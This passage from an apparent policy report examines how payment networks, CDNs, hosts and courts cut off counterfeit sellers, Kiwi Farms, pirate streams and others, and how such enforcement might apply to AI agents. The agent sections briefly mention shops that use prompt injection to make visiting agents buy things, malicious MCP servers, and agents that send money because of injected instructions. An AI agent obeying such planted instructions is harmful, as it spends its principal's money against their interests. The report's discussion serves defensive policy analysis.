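The two trades behind this average had very different results. Among drug sellers, purchases stopped succeeding in 13% of cases where the account had drawn a complaint and 18% of cases where it had not, so there is no sign that complaints closed anyone down. Among software sellers, the figures were 38% and 18%. The numbers of accounts are small (the 38% is 6 out of 16), and brand owners did not choose their targets at random. Some sellers that seem to have stopped may also have reopened after the study ended, or simply refused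 orders they suspected of being tests.

Other evidence supports the result for software. One large software company had complained about every seller of counterfeit software the researchers knew of, and then pursued each new account as it opened. A bank that took on such a client could expect another complaint within weeks. In late November 2011 a seller called OEMPay told its affiliates that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. A participant in a Russian-language forum soon wrote that all the programs of this kind had closed, though two had kept their banks. Because only a brand's owner could complain about copies of it, those two removed the complaining company's products and continued to sell counterfeits of other companies' software.

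*Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals* (Park, 2016) tested the approach on services that take websites offline for a fee. Undermining their payments limited what they could do and made accepting payments riskier, which suggests that the approach can work outside the counterfeit trade.

### How quickly sellers came back, and at what price

Sellers with spare accounts could switch banks at once. In 13 of the 33 moves to a different bank after a complaint, the seller used an account the researchers had already seen, which it had probably kept in reserve. A drug seller called 33Drugs spread its payments over accounts at four banks. Keeping several accounts open costs money, but sellers that used one account at a time, such as Mailien, had to turn customers away during each change.

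PharmCash, another drug seller, kept replacing the accounts it lost. It had one account in Mauritius and one in Georgia when complaints arrived in mid-November 2011. Both were out of use within two months, which was slower than usual, and PharmCash opened a new one at each bank. After another round of complaints, it moved to two Chinese banks. With each closure, a seller could lose weeks of work and the money its bank had held back, in many cases more than $1 million. But a brand owner could start the process with a purchase of a few tens of dollars.

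Investigators could learn about a seller's account only if a test purchase reached the bank, so sellers also tried to keep them from buying anything. Fourteen drug sellers telephoned some buyers to confirm their orders, and others asked for a driving licence or a prescription. These checks also put off real customers. After one seller began asking new customers for photo identification, an affiliate complained that only about 10% of orders were going through. Some sellers that lost their card accounts tried bank transfers, cash on delivery or Bitcoin. By all accounts, these alternatives had failed for the software sellers by 2012.

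Sellers had more success disguising their payments. When the study began in 2010, close to 90% of drug payments carried the correct category code. Visa then named those codes as high-risk in its new rules, and within about a year sellers were miscoding most of their payments, for example as groceries or cosmetics. One software seller ran its sales through the account of a car rental agency in Spain. Anybody can report such an account, and banks close it quickly once they know, but someone has to notice the disguise first.

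The networks depend on acquirers and processors to notice violations, but some of these firms have helped merchants evade the rules. In May 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, announced that a court had ordered the processor Cliq and two executives to pay $6.5 million for breaking a 2015 order. According to *Order Granting FTC Sanctions*, the 2015 order barred Cliq from serving merchants who had been put on the MATCH list for reasons such as fraud, and from helping clients avoid monitoring by spreading their sales over several accounts. Cliq had processed hundreds of millions of dollars for merchants on the list. It had also run "friendly" transactions, extra payments that made the chargeback rate look lower than it was. If Cliq charged 10%, as high-risk providers sometimes do, its fees on $200 million would have been $20 million before costs,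 about three times the sanction.

Two other FTC cases involved processors accused of handling payments for deceptive businesses. Payments Dive reported in September 2026 that Humboldt Merchant Services would pay $12 million to settle one of them. The FTC alleged that over 1,000 of the merchants Humboldt served from 2021 to 2023 were shams, and that roughly $100 million had passed through their accounts. Nuvei, a Canadian processor, agreed to pay $4.85 million. Subscription Insider's *Nuvei to Pay $4.85M to Settle FTC Claims Over Merchant Screening* describes the allegation that the company handled more than $30 million for a tech-support business accused of deceiving its customers. Neither firm admitted wrongdoing. Shared lists and monitoring did not stop such businesses from finding willing processors, though cases that reach a regulator cannot show how common the practice is.

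### Four contested cases

Few people defended counterfeit sellers. In the following cases, people disagreed about who should decide what can be paid for, as well as whether cutting off payments worked.

In December 2010, days after WikiLeaks began publishing US diplomatic cables, PayPal, Mastercard and Visa stopped handling donations to it. No court had convicted WikiLeaks of a crime. WikiLeaks said the blockade had destroyed 95% of its revenue, and in October 2011 it suspended publishing to concentrate on raising money. Supporters still sent bitcoin and bank transfers, and from 2012 they could also give through a French fund and an American foundation that accepted cards and passed the money on. Card donations through an Icelandic processor resumed in 2013 after Iceland's courts ruled against the processor. The blockade did severe financial damage, but WikiLeaks survived and the cables stayed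 online, where people could read them without paying anyone.

In US online gambling, the rule came from a legislature. A 2006 law made it illegal for gambling businesses to accept most payments for unlawful online bets, and regulations that took full effect in 2010 required banks and card networks to have procedures for blocking them. Levchenko and colleagues cited Visa's blocking of such payments as a precedent for their own proposal. PartyGaming, then one of the largest operators, left the US market when the law passed, but PokerStars and Full Tilt Poker stayed and took many of its customers. In April 2011 federal prosecutors charged the founders of both, alleging that the companies had disguised payments as purchases of goods such as jewellery and golf balls from invented online shops. Prosecutors also seized the sites' web addresses, and the two companies stopped taking American players'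 money. Blocking payments had driven out the operators that were willing to obey the law, but removing the biggest of the rest took criminal charges. Payment firms are still under pressure. *Payment processors targeted in Florida gambling lawsuit* (Lucy, 2026) reported in August 2026 that a Florida casino case named five payment companies as defendants.

Pornhub changed its conduct faster than any other target. In December 2020 a New York Times column described videos of child abuse and rape on the site, and within a week Visa and Mastercard had stopped processing payments there. Mastercard said its own investigation had confirmed unlawful content. Pornhub had already restricted uploads to verified users, and days after the networks' decision it removed all videos from unverified accounts, about ten million videos and most of its library. In 2021 Mastercard began requiring banks to make sure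 adult sites checked the age and identity of people in uploaded videos. Pornhub stayed online, supported mainly by advertising, but performers who had broken no rules and sold lawful videos through it lost their card income.

The removal of adult games in 2025 started with a letter from Collective Shout, an Australian campaign group. The letter, published on 11 July, asked Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and three other payment companies to stop serving platforms that hosted games about rape, incest and child sexual abuse. 404 Media reports that Steam, the largest shop for PC games, banned "certain kinds of adult content" on 15 July, and that the smaller shop itch.io hid every adult game from its listings on 23 July. Steam's new rule required developers to meet the standards of payment processors and banks, according to 404 Media's article *Steam Bends to Payment Processors on Porn Games*.

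Steam and itch.io responded differently because Steam knew more about the games it sold. It approves every game before sale, so it could remove particular titles. Anyone can publish on itch.io, which had over two million pages and did not trust its users' labels. In *Update on NSFW content* (2025), itch.io explained that it was too small to push back and that losing PayPal would have stopped it paying many creators, whatever kind of game they made. *No Mercy*, the game that started the campaign, had been gone from itch.io since April.

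Nobody in the chain accepted responsibility for the decision. Mastercard said on 1 August that it had not evaluated any game and allowed all lawful purchases. Valve, which owns Steam, said in GamingOnLinux's *Mastercard release a statement about game stores, payment processors and adult content* (2025) that Mastercard had declined to speak to it directly and had spoken to processors and their acquiring banks. Valve said the processors then rejected its policy of selling any legal game, citing Mastercard's rule on damage to its brand. Both accounts can be accurate. As PC Gamer pointed out, Mastercard is neither the cardholder's bank nor the shop's, so it can state a broad standard and leave nervous banks to apply it. GamesMarket reported that Stripe, one of itch.io's processors, was itself under pressure from its banking partners.

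Itch.io partly lifted its restrictions. On 31 July it began listing free adult games again if the developer ticked a "no payments" box, as Engadget's *Itch.io starts reindexing free NSFW content* reported. It continued negotiating over paid games, suspended Stripe payments for adult content and looked for processors more willing to handle it. Steam kept its new rule. By September 2026 Steam was also asking Australians to link a credit card to prove they were adults. Plunkett (2026), in *Steam Is Asking Australians To Verify They're Adults*, objected that millions of Australians do not have one.

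In each of these cases, the networks' rules had the most effect on organisations that wanted to keep a legitimate business. Pornhub and Steam changed within days, and PartyGaming left a whole country. Operators willing to lie to banks lasted for years, which suggests that such rules may not stop determined offenders.

### What carries over to AI agents

Card rules would work on AI agents much as they did on spam when the wrongdoer is the one being paid. A company that sells access to an agent built for fraud has to charge its customers, so investigators can subscribe, trace the acquirer and complain. Something similar happened to Civitai, a site for sharing AI models that people had used to make sexual images of others without their consent. It lost its card processor in May 2025, and 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that users could no longer buy the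 site's currency or start memberships by card. Investigators could also expose a shop that uses prompt injection to make visiting agents buy things, by sending their own agent and checking what it ordered. Neither method works against someone who downloads a free model and runs it at home.

An agent is usually the buyer, though, and the conditions that made enforcement work against sellers mostly don't apply to buyers. Sellers of counterfeit drugs had to find one of the few acquirers willing to take them, while buyers can get a card from any of thousands of issuers. The spam researchers used a specialist issuer that let them create prepaid Visa cards on demand, and they used a new card for each transaction. When some sellers began rejecting cards from particular issuers, the researchers arranged to use several issuers. They had a university and its lawyers behind them, whereas an anonymous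 criminal would face more questions or would use stolen cards. Still, a buyer loses far less when a card is cancelled than a seller does when a merchant account is closed, since no bank is holding back 10% of the buyer's money.

Test purchases are also much less useful against AI agents. One purchase of a counterfeit proves a breach because the sale itself breaks the rules. But an owner who means harm might have an agent buy computing time or advertising, which are lawful purchases that look the same as everybody else's. The harm happens later and elsewhere, and the hosting company or advertising platform is better placed to see it than the card network. Nobody is in quite the same position as a brand owner, who knows at once that a sale is unauthorised and has a commercial reason to keep complaining.

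Of these conditions, payment firms could most easily recreate the high cost of re-entry after losing access. For example, they could require a deposit from anyone operating agents that spend money, and share a list of operators whose access they had revoked. Deposits would be hardest on small developers, much as itch.io was less able than Steam to resist pressure from payment firms. The card networks' new programmes for agents identify which payments agents make, which would give payment firms a group of operators to whom they could apply such terms.

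Drug sellers used the correct category code for their payments while doing so had few consequences. Most stopped when Visa attached stricter rules to the code, even though miscoding carried heavy penalties. This suggests that if declaring an agent brings lower limits or a deposit, some owners will probably go back to saved card numbers.

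## What happened when content delivery networks and hosts withdrew service

Card networks can cut off a website's income, but a site that needs little money can carry on without them. Mastercard, Visa and PayPal dropped Kiwi Farms, the largest online harassment forum, in 2016. *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) found no overall effect on its members' activity. In 2022 the companies that kept the forum reachable dropped it as well. That cut its activity by about half for several months, but the forum survived.

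### Why a site can go offline without its CDN

Every website runs on a computer with an IP address, the number other computers use to reach it. Anyone who knows the number can flood that computer with junk requests until real visitors cannot get through, an attack known as distributed denial of service (DDoS). Vu and colleagues put the price of hiring such an attack at as little as $10. A site that uses a content delivery network (CDN) publishes the CDN's address instead of its own. Visitors connect to the CDN, which discards suspicious requests and passes the rest to the site's own computer, whose address stays hidden.

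If a content delivery network (CDN) stops serving a site, the site's pages and posts stay where they were, usually with a separate hosting company. The site can come back by publishing its real address, but then attackers can find it too. In 2017, hackers asked Cloudflare, one of the largest CDNs, to stop protecting a neo-Nazi site so that they could knock it offline. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, described the request in *Why We Terminated Daily Stormer*.

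Cloudflare argues that a CDN is the wrong place to deal with harmful content. Cloudflare's *Out of the Clouds and into the weeds* explains that the company cannot remove content it does not host, so it forwards complaints to the host. Cloudflare also sells hosting, and it does take down material such as malware and fraud that it hosts itself. The ADL, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism and extremism, disputes Cloudflare's "pass-through" defence, pointing out that Amazon Web Services, a rival infrastructure company, has explicit rules for cutting off customers whose content incites violence.

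For a site that people want to attack, losing Cloudflare's protection can have much the same practical effect as losing its host, at least until it finds another protector. Cloudflare is right that withdrawing protection deletes nothing, but Prince acknowledged in 2017 that anyone who upset people online would be knocked offline without a network like Cloudflare's in front of them.

### Cloudflare's three terminations

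The neo-Nazi site was the Daily Stormer, which had helped organise a deadly rally in Charlottesville, Virginia, in August 2017. Morris (2017) reported that GoDaddy and then Google revoked the site's domain registration, and that Cloudflare closed its account. Prince said the tipping point was the site's claim that Cloudflare secretly supported its ideology. He still called the decision dangerous, because Cloudflare handled around 10% of internet requests and, without clear rules, a few companies of that size could largely determine what stayed online. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also warned of a dangerous precedent.

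The Daily Stormer soon came back through a Cloudflare competitor that advertised its refusal to respond to legal process, Prince wrote in *Terminating Service for 8Chan* (August 2019). The post announced Cloudflare's second termination, of the forum 8chan. The suspect in a mass shooting in El Paso, Texas, appeared to have posted a statement there just before the attack, as had the gunman in Christchurch, New Zealand, earlier that year. Prince conceded that 8chan might not have broken the letter of the law but called it lawless by design. The forum went down as soon as Cloudflare withdrew service, according to CRN's *Cloudflare Cuts Service For 'Cesspool Of Hate' 8Chan After El Paso Shooting* (2019). Prince wrote that Cloudflare had solved its own problem but not the Internet's, and he expected 8chan to return, as it later did.

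By 2022 Cloudflare had decided that both terminations were policy mistakes. In *Cloudflare's abuse policies & approach*, Prince and Starzak reported that after each one, authoritarian governments made many more attempts to have Cloudflare drop human rights organisations, often quoting the company's own reasons. They compared security services to telephone service, which a phone company does not cut off for saying something awful, and concluded that Cloudflare should not hold the power to withdraw security services on such grounds.

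Cloudflare published its abuse policy on 31 August 2022 and blocked Kiwi Farms on 3 September. Prince's *Blocking Kiwifarms* gave the reason as an immediate threat to human life that had escalated over the previous 48 hours. Cloudflare had reported the threats to police in several countries, but the legal process was moving more slowly than the danger. Prince insisted that the policy still stood. Its first exception came after three days, which suggests that a CDN's promise of neutrality does little to settle in advance how it will act.

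### How Kiwi Farms came back

The pressure on Cloudflare began in August 2022, after a member of the forum Kiwi Farms falsely told police in London, Ontario, that a Canadian trans activist had committed murders and was planning more. Such reports are meant to bring armed officers to the victim's home. After further harassment, the activist started a Twitter campaign on 22 August to make technology companies drop the forum.

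Vu and colleagues had been collecting the forum's public posts for years, so they had a nearly complete record of 10.1 million posts by about 59,000 users from 2013 to the end of 2022. They added 525,000 messages from the forum's Telegram channels, 4.6 million posts from its main rival, Lolcow Farm, and 11,076 tweets from the campaign. They took estimates of visits to six of the forum's domain names from July to December 2022 from a measurement company. They checked these estimates against traffic records from their own systems and found that the two rose and fell together fairly closely, with a correlation of 0.83.

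| Date in 2022 | Event | Effect on the forum |
|---|---|---|
| 23 August | Attackers flood the forum | Posts fall about 35%, then recover the next day |
| 27–28 August | Internet providers discard its traffic | Offline for two days |
| 3 September | Cloudflare withdraws | Activity falls about 20%; the forum stays up at a Russian domain name |
| 5 September | DDoS-Guard, a Russian competitor, withdraws | The Russian name stops working and activity drops sharply |
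| 15 September | DiamWall, a third protection firm, withdraws | Offline from 19 to 26 September |
| 27 September | The operator restores the forum | Online for about a month |
| 23 October | Zayo, one of about 15 top-level networks that link the rest of the internet, blocks it | Offline for a week |
| 30 October | The operator routes traffic through other networks | Mostly stable, at about half the earlier activity |

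Cloudflare's withdrawal alone therefore did little. It took a series of refusals to take the forum offline, and the forum was back online 24 days after the first one. The operator had used open-source software to build a filter against junk traffic and had moved the forum to his own hosting company. He already had experience with such refusals, because hundreds of hosting providers had turned the forum away between 2014 and 2019.

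At first, the publicity brought more people in. Worldwide searches for the forum rose sevenfold after Cloudflare's announcement, and visits jumped for a few days. As each domain name failed, visitors tried the next one. Discussion moved to Telegram, and on some days in October and November, Telegram messages and forum posts together well exceeded the forum's volume before the disruption. Most users returned when the forum did. Vu and colleagues saw no significant change in activity at Lolcow Farm, a rival forum. Its users post anonymously, so a small migration could have gone unnoticed. Lolcow Farm also serves as a rough comparison, because a general decline in such forums would probably have shown up there too.

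By the end of the year, posts, threads, active users and visits had all fallen by about half. Members who stayed posted almost as often as before, so most of the fall came from people leaving. The core members, 9% of the total, had written 80% of all posts. About half of them posted again after the disruption, compared with 13% of casual members. These figures overstate how many people the disruption drove away, because they include everyone who had posted since 2013, and many had presumably stopped years earlier. The forum also gained about 1,500 newcomers, whose posts for two weeks scored at least twice as high as before on an automated toxicity scale.

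The campaigners lost interest much sooner than the operator did. They sent almost 900 tweets on their busiest day in August, fewer than 100 a day a few weeks later, and almost none two weeks after that. At one point the forum regained its old level of activity. Then, between May and July 2023, it moved mostly to the dark web, which people can reach only with special software. A later attempt to return to the ordinary web was unstable.

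In the formula for harm prevented, coverage and detection were both close to 100%, since nearly all visitors came through Cloudflare and it refused them all. The result therefore depended on substitution, which, measured by posts, was about 80% just after Cloudflare left and about 50% after the longer series of refusals, or more if Telegram is included. But posts are a poor measure of harm. Vu and colleagues had no data on offline harassment, and if the members who stayed were also the most dangerous, halving the posts could have prevented much less than half the harm.

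A refusal by Harica, a Greek organisation, would have been the hardest for the forum to get round, because Harica was one of only two organisations that issued security certificates for dark-web addresses such as the forum's. In May 2023 it announced that it would revoke the forum's certificates, but it postponed the decision a day later after someone pointed out how few alternatives the forum had.

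### When courts and regulators order the blocking

Orders to block pirate sports streams avoid the problem Cloudflare had of deciding alone, but they have caused far more collateral damage. Most of them bind internet providers, the companies that connect homes and offices. If a provider blocks a CDN's IP address, it cuts off every site that shares the address. According to *La Liga's war on piracy is breaking the internet in Spain*, Cloudflare's head of policy, Alissa Starzak, told TechRadar that some addresses serve hundreds of thousands or even millions of domain names.

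Italy's system, Piracy Shield, started in early 2024 under a law that parliament had passed unanimously. A rights holder enters a domain name or IP address into the platform, with evidence of piracy, and internet providers must block it within 30 minutes. Neither the providers nor AGCOM, the communications regulator that runs the platform, checks the claim first. In February 2024, blocking one Cloudflare IP address made more than 40,000 websites unreachable from Italy. That October, a request to block one of Google's domain names made Google Drive and YouTube unavailable for several hours.

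AGCOM does not publish the list of blocks. For *90th Minute*, Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues used a leaked copy and confirmed its entries through two official or industry lookup sites. By June 2025 the list held 10,918 IP addresses, 98.6% of them still blocked. The researchers then searched internet records for sites that the blocks affected but no request had named, and found 7,114 domain names. Of these, 1,931 responded, and the researchers classified 1,127 by opening each page. They counted 617 streaming sites and 510 sites unrelated to streaming, including a car mechanic's and a nunnery's. The 510 is a minimum because most of the affected names did not respond.

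Nearly all of this damage came from blocking addresses. The affected names stayed blocked for about 320 days on average, often because a hosting company had passed a blocked address on to a new customer. A Portuguese hosting firm learned of a block only when it lost email contact with Italian clients. Since October 2024, owners have been able to ask AGCOM to lift a block, but they first have to discover that it exists.

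Pirate sites could move to addresses that were not blocked. Of 6,630 blocked domain names that the researchers could track, 4,039 later pointed to at least one such address. Some of these moves may not have been evasion, because sites also change address for ordinary reasons. Evidence on whether the blocking reduced piracy is thin. TorrentFreak's *Piracy Shield May Reduce Illegal Sports Streaming, Traffic Analysis Suggests* (2024) described early signs of a reduction, while TorrentFreak's *Sports Piracy Damages Soar in Italy Despite 'Piracy Shield' Blocking Efforts* found a limited effect on piracy rates and rising losses for rights holders.

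The Italian scheme has nevertheless grown. By October 2026 it had blocked more than 121,000 domain names and 20,000 IP addresses, according to Zazoom's *Piracy Shield come è cambiata la lotta alla pirateria online in Italia* (2026). AGCOM also fined Cloudflare €14 million, and an administrative court in Rome upheld the fine on 17 July 2026. According to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Piracy Shield*, Cloudflare said it would appeal, arguing that Piracy Shield conflicts with European Union law and lets private parties block lawful content without meaningful checks.

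Spain's blocks are shorter but much broader. In December 2024 a Barcelona court ordered internet providers to block addresses linked to pirate streams during matches in LaLiga, the country's top football league. According to TechRadar's *Spain's LaLiga blocks US government's Freedom.gov portal in piracy crackdown*, the league can add addresses without going back to a judge and has had about 3,000 blocked on a typical weekend.

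The best measurements come from the Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI), a non-profit that tracks censorship with tests on volunteers' devices. OONI's *Collateral Damage of IP-Based Blocking During LALIGA Football Streaming in Spain* covers January to June 2026. OONI counted an IP address as blocked if, within an hour, more than 90% of attempts to reach it from a Spanish network failed while fewer than 1% failed from a control site in Frankfurt. It then checked which of 9.2 million popular domain names used the blocked addresses.

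The blocks affected 554,507 of those names, or about 6%, at some point during matches. The affected sites included those of Amnesty International Ireland and the Australian Senate. During most broadcasts, providers affected more than 400,000 names by blocking only 4 to 20 addresses within an hour. Cloudflare's main network accounted for 90% of the affected names, and a single address belonging to the website host Squarespace accounted for another 18,592.

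OONI counted domain names that also had an unblocked IP address, so some of the sites may still have opened. The count also does not show how many people tried to visit them. Cloudflare partly sponsored the research, and LaLiga questions the method. Even if the true figure were a tenth as large, the blocks would have affected over 55,000 domain names, more than seven times the number of IP addresses blocked (7,441).

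Legal and political challenges have not stopped the Spanish blocks. A committee of Spain's Congress rejected a non-binding proposal to end them in October 2025. In June 2026, Bustos wrote in *Tebas tiene coartada para seguir bloqueando internet durante el Mundial* that Congress now wanted to ban the blocks, but they resumed with the new season, as Camiña (2026) reported in *¿Tienes problemas de conexión cuando hay partido?*. In November the blocks made the support forum of Movistar, an internet provider, unreachable. On 27 November the Constitutional Court declined to hear an appeal from RootedCON, a cybersecurity association. Van der Sar stresses in *Spain's Constitutional Court Won't Hear Challenge to LaLiga's Piracy IP Blocks* that the court did not rule on whether the blocks are lawful. The court also declined to hear Cloudflare's appeal, according to ADSLZone's *El Constitucional se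 pronuncia sobre los bloqueos de LaLiga* (2026). RootedCON and Cloudflare may still be able to take their cases to the European Court of Human Rights.

French court orders allow more precise blocking because they also bind the CDN, which can identify which customer each request is for and refuse one site without affecting others at the same address. In April 2026 a Paris court told Cloudflare to block 37 domain names linked to pirate motor racing streams by any effective means. Cloudflare blocked them through its CDN but not through its public DNS resolver, which looks up the addresses of domain names. The broadcaster Canal+ asked for penalties of €50,000 per site per day, and the court refused, as Van der Sar reported in *Cloudflare Keeps 1.1.1.1 Out of Piracy Blocking, Escapes Penalties in France*. Blocking through a CDN works only on that CDN's customers, so a pirate site can escape it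 by changing CDN, as Kiwi Farms did.

### Where the comparison with agents fails

A forum needs a public address so that its members can find it, but attackers and campaigners can find it too. An AI agent usually starts its own connections and needs no public address, so a flooding attack is little threat to it. A CDN also has no protection to withdraw from the agent, because the CDN's customer is the website the agent visits.

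The agent's owner also has no audience to lose by moving to another host. Kiwi Farms shrank mainly because many of its users did not follow it from one domain name to the next, but an agent's owner can move the whole operation. The forum needed 24 days and a skilled operator to recover, while an owner with a spare account and a copy of the agent's software might need only minutes. Substitution of around 50% therefore looks too low an estimate for an owner determined to continue.

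The forum is a better comparison for harmful services that agents have to find. A malicious MCP server or a website carrying a prompt injection needs an address that agents can reach. If a host or CDN drops a malicious server, agents set up to use it will fail to connect until somebody gives them a new address, and some owners won't bother. A host can also shut down an agent running on its machines, which a CDN can't do.

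The problem of collateral damage could apply more directly to agents. An AI company may run thousands of customers' agents from a few shared IP addresses, so a website that blocked one address because of a single abusive agent would also block every other agent using it. This is one reason for CDNs to identify agents by cryptographic signature instead of IP address.

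## What the law requires of intermediaries and lets them refuse

Most of the intermediaries that AI agents use can largely decide for themselves whom to serve, because US law rarely holds them liable for what others do through their systems and rarely requires them to serve anyone. Cloudflare, for example, dropped Kiwi Farms without a court order. Italian internet providers, by contrast, block addresses because a statute requires them to do so within 30 minutes. It is less clear what intermediaries can do about an agent that ignores a refusal. In August 2026 a federal appeals court gave a first, narrow answer in a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity.

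### Three ways to make an intermediary responsible

Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act in 1996, partly in response to the Prodigy ruling, which had penalised an online service for screening its users' messages. Under Section 230, courts may not treat an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. The law also protects a service that removes material in good faith. The immunity is close to total for the claims it covers. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an appeals court held that AOL was not liable for offensive advertisements that an anonymous user had posted with Kenneth Zeran's telephone number, even though Zeran had told the company about them. The main exceptions are federal crimes, intellectual property and, since 2018, some claims about sex trafficking.

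Section 230 would probably protect a social network from most claims over the 200,000 false posts in Desai and Riedl's example, because the posts would still be someone else's information. It offers much less protection to a company whose system carries out an action, such as sending a bank payment or deleting customer records, because a claim over that action is not about publishing.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, relied on this distinction in *HomeAway v. Santa Monica* (2019). The city had barred rental platforms from completing bookings for homes not on its register. The court held that Section 230 did not block the rule, because the platforms had to check bookings against the register but did not have to review or remove any listing. A legislature could likewise bar platforms from completing certain transactions for an agent whose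 operator has not registered.

Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a company that hosts users' files avoids copyright damages if it promptly removes a file after a proper notice from the copyright owner and has a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts. A user who objects can get the file back after 10 to 14 business days, unless the owner sues. The European Union's Digital Services Act, fully in force since February 2024, takes a similar approach to all illegal content. A host that learns of such content must act promptly and give the affected user its reasons. Neither law imposes a general duty to monitor.

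The EU law requires less of CDNs, which it treats as caching services that store temporary copies to speed up delivery. A CDN must delete its copy once it knows that the original has been removed, or that a court or authority has ordered its removal. A complaint alone doesn't create this duty. This arrangement is close to the division of labour that Cloudflare argues for.

A malicious MCP server can stay online until someone reports it and the host removes it, but a tool call is over in a moment, so a useful notice would have to target the account or key behind the call. Notices can also be wrong. Urban, Karaganis and Schofield's *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016) examined a sample from 108 million automated copyright requests. About 4% targeted material that plainly did not match the copyrighted work, and more than a quarter raised some doubt about their validity. If a competitor's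 mistaken notice closed an agent developer's account, the developer could lose two weeks of business before getting the account back.

An intermediary must comply with a direct order. Courts and regulators order internet providers to block pirate streams, and US sanctions law requires companies to freeze the property of listed people and organisations. Even an accidental breach of US sanctions can bring a civil penalty, so banks have a strong reason to screen every payment. Sanctions lists identify their targets by name, but an order against an AI agent would need to specify its operator, an account or a signing key, because unrelated agents may share its network address.

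| Design | What creates a duty to act | What limits wrongful refusals | Possible use against agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-total immunity (Section 230) | Usually nothing | Competition and the firm's own interests | A platform may delete an agent's posts or leave them up |
| Removal after notice (US copyright law, Digital Services Act) | A notice, or other knowledge of illegal material | Objections, reasons and complaint procedures | A host removes a malicious MCP server |
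| Direct order | A court, a regulator or a sanctions list | An appeal, often after the block has begun | A bank freezes a named operator's account |

### Why Visa and Cox escaped liability

In *Perfect 10 v. Visa* (2007), a publisher of nude photographs tried to hold card networks liable for websites that sold stolen copies of its pictures. The publisher had sent Visa, Mastercard and several banks notices identifying the sites, but the companies kept processing the payments. The Ninth Circuit dismissed the case two to one.

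A company can be liable for someone else's copyright infringement if it knows of the infringement and contributes to it materially. The majority held that the card networks had not contributed materially, because the websites copied and displayed the photographs on their own computers and could have done so without taking card payments. Payments made infringement more profitable, but the majority considered this too indirect a contribution. A company can also be liable if it profits from an infringement that it has the right and ability to control. The majority accepted that Visa could put financial pressure on a site but did not consider this control, because Visa could not remove a picture from anyone's server.

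Judge Alex Kozinski dissented. The sites were selling the pictures, and he doubted they could sell many without cards. The card networks' own rules already forbade illegal sales and let the networks stop serving the sellers. The studies of spam-advertised shops a few years later supported his description of how such businesses work, finding that merchant accounts were the hardest part to replace. But the majority also worried that if handling payments made Visa liable for the copying, it would be hard to explain why the company supplying the site's electricity was not liable too.

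The Supreme Court narrowed liability further in *Cox v. Sony* on 25 March 2026. Record companies had sent Cox, a large internet provider, more than 160,000 notices about subscribers who were sharing music illegally. In the two years the case covered, Cox disconnected 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion in 2019. An appeals court later threw out the damages but agreed that Cox had contributed to the infringement by continuing to serve people it knew were likely to infringe again.

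All nine justices ruled for Cox. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that to be liable a provider must intend its service to be used for infringement, and that knowing about infringement is not enough. A copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or tailored its service to it. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed with the result but thought this rule unnecessarily narrow. Sotomayor warned that it would make the 1998 law's conditional immunity obsolete, since a provider that faces no liability has no reason to meet the conditions.

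*Cox* is about copyright, but the Supreme Court had reasoned similarly about terrorism in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). It held that social networks had not aided an attack on an Istanbul nightclub merely by letting the Islamic State use services open to everyone. The two cases suggest that a general-purpose US gateway or API platform would seldom be liable for what a stranger's agent does, even after a warning. A company that sold an MCP server designed for card fraud would have much less protection.

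These rulings also reverse the incentive in the earlier hypothetical, where liability led a firm to refuse every flagged call. If expected liability is close to zero, the same firm will let the calls through to earn its fee, unless the harm falls on its own business or customers.

### Existing duties that affect agents

No law in the United States or the European Union yet appears to require gateways, API platforms, CDNs or card networks in general to screen AI agents. The EU's AI Act mostly regulates the companies that provide AI systems and the organisations that use them. It also requires companies that supply tools or services for a high-risk AI system to agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and technical access it needs to comply, though many free and open-source suppliers are exempt. This provision does not require suppliers to refuse harmful calls.

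Older financial rules do affect agents, including the customer checks that Denton would build on. Since October 2024, UK payment firms have also had to reimburse most people who are tricked into sending a bank transfer to a fraudster, up to £85,000 per claim. The sender's and recipient's firms split the cost equally, so the recipient's firm has a reason to look for fraudsters among its customers. Regulators designed the scheme for deceived people, and it is uncertain how they would treat a customer whose agent sent the money because of a prompt injection.

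The UK scheme avoids part of the problem that *Perfect 10* raised, because a victim does not have to prove that the bank contributed to the fraud. It covers a defined type of loss, caps the amount and sets in advance who pays. A similar rule for agents would be easiest to write for payments, where the loss is a sum of money, and much harder for harms such as a flood of false posts, where no single transaction shows who lost what.

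### When officials apply pressure

A government that cannot order an intermediary to refuse service may still ask it to. In June 2015 Tom Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wrote to the heads of Visa and Mastercard urging them to stop processing payments for advertisements on Backpage.com, a classifieds site with many advertisements for sex. Both companies cut the site off within days. Backpage sued, and in *Backpage v. Dart* (2015) the Seventh Circuit ruled against the sheriff. Judge Richard Posner wrote that the letters were threats that invoked the sheriff's office and suggested the networks might be prosecuted. The site also carried lawful advertisements, and Dart had tried to shut it down without proving a case against it in court.

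In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court confirmed that officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but may not use their power over a third party to punish or suppress speech. Maria Vullo, then New York's financial regulator, had allegedly told the insurance market Lloyd's that the state would overlook some unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped doing business with gun groups such as the National Rifle Association (NRA). The justices held unanimously that, if this was true, Vullo had violated the First Amendment. To decide whether an official's message is coercive, courts look at its wording and tone, the official's authority, how the recipient understood it, and whether it mentioned consequences.

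Winning on the principle does not guarantee a remedy. In July 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from the NRA's claim for damages, because earlier cases had not made it clear enough that the rule applied to facts like these. It can also be hard to prove that the pressure caused the refusal. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), people whose posts social networks had removed could not sue over pressure from federal officials, partly because the networks had their own reasons to remove such posts. A CDN or card network will usually also have its own reasons to refuse service.

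The speech cases offer limited help to a person when a bank refuses to serve their agent. That person may have a free speech claim if the agent publishes articles or collects material for a journalist, but usually not if it rents computers or buys groceries. Limits on official pressure over ordinary transactions have come mainly from politics and banking policy.

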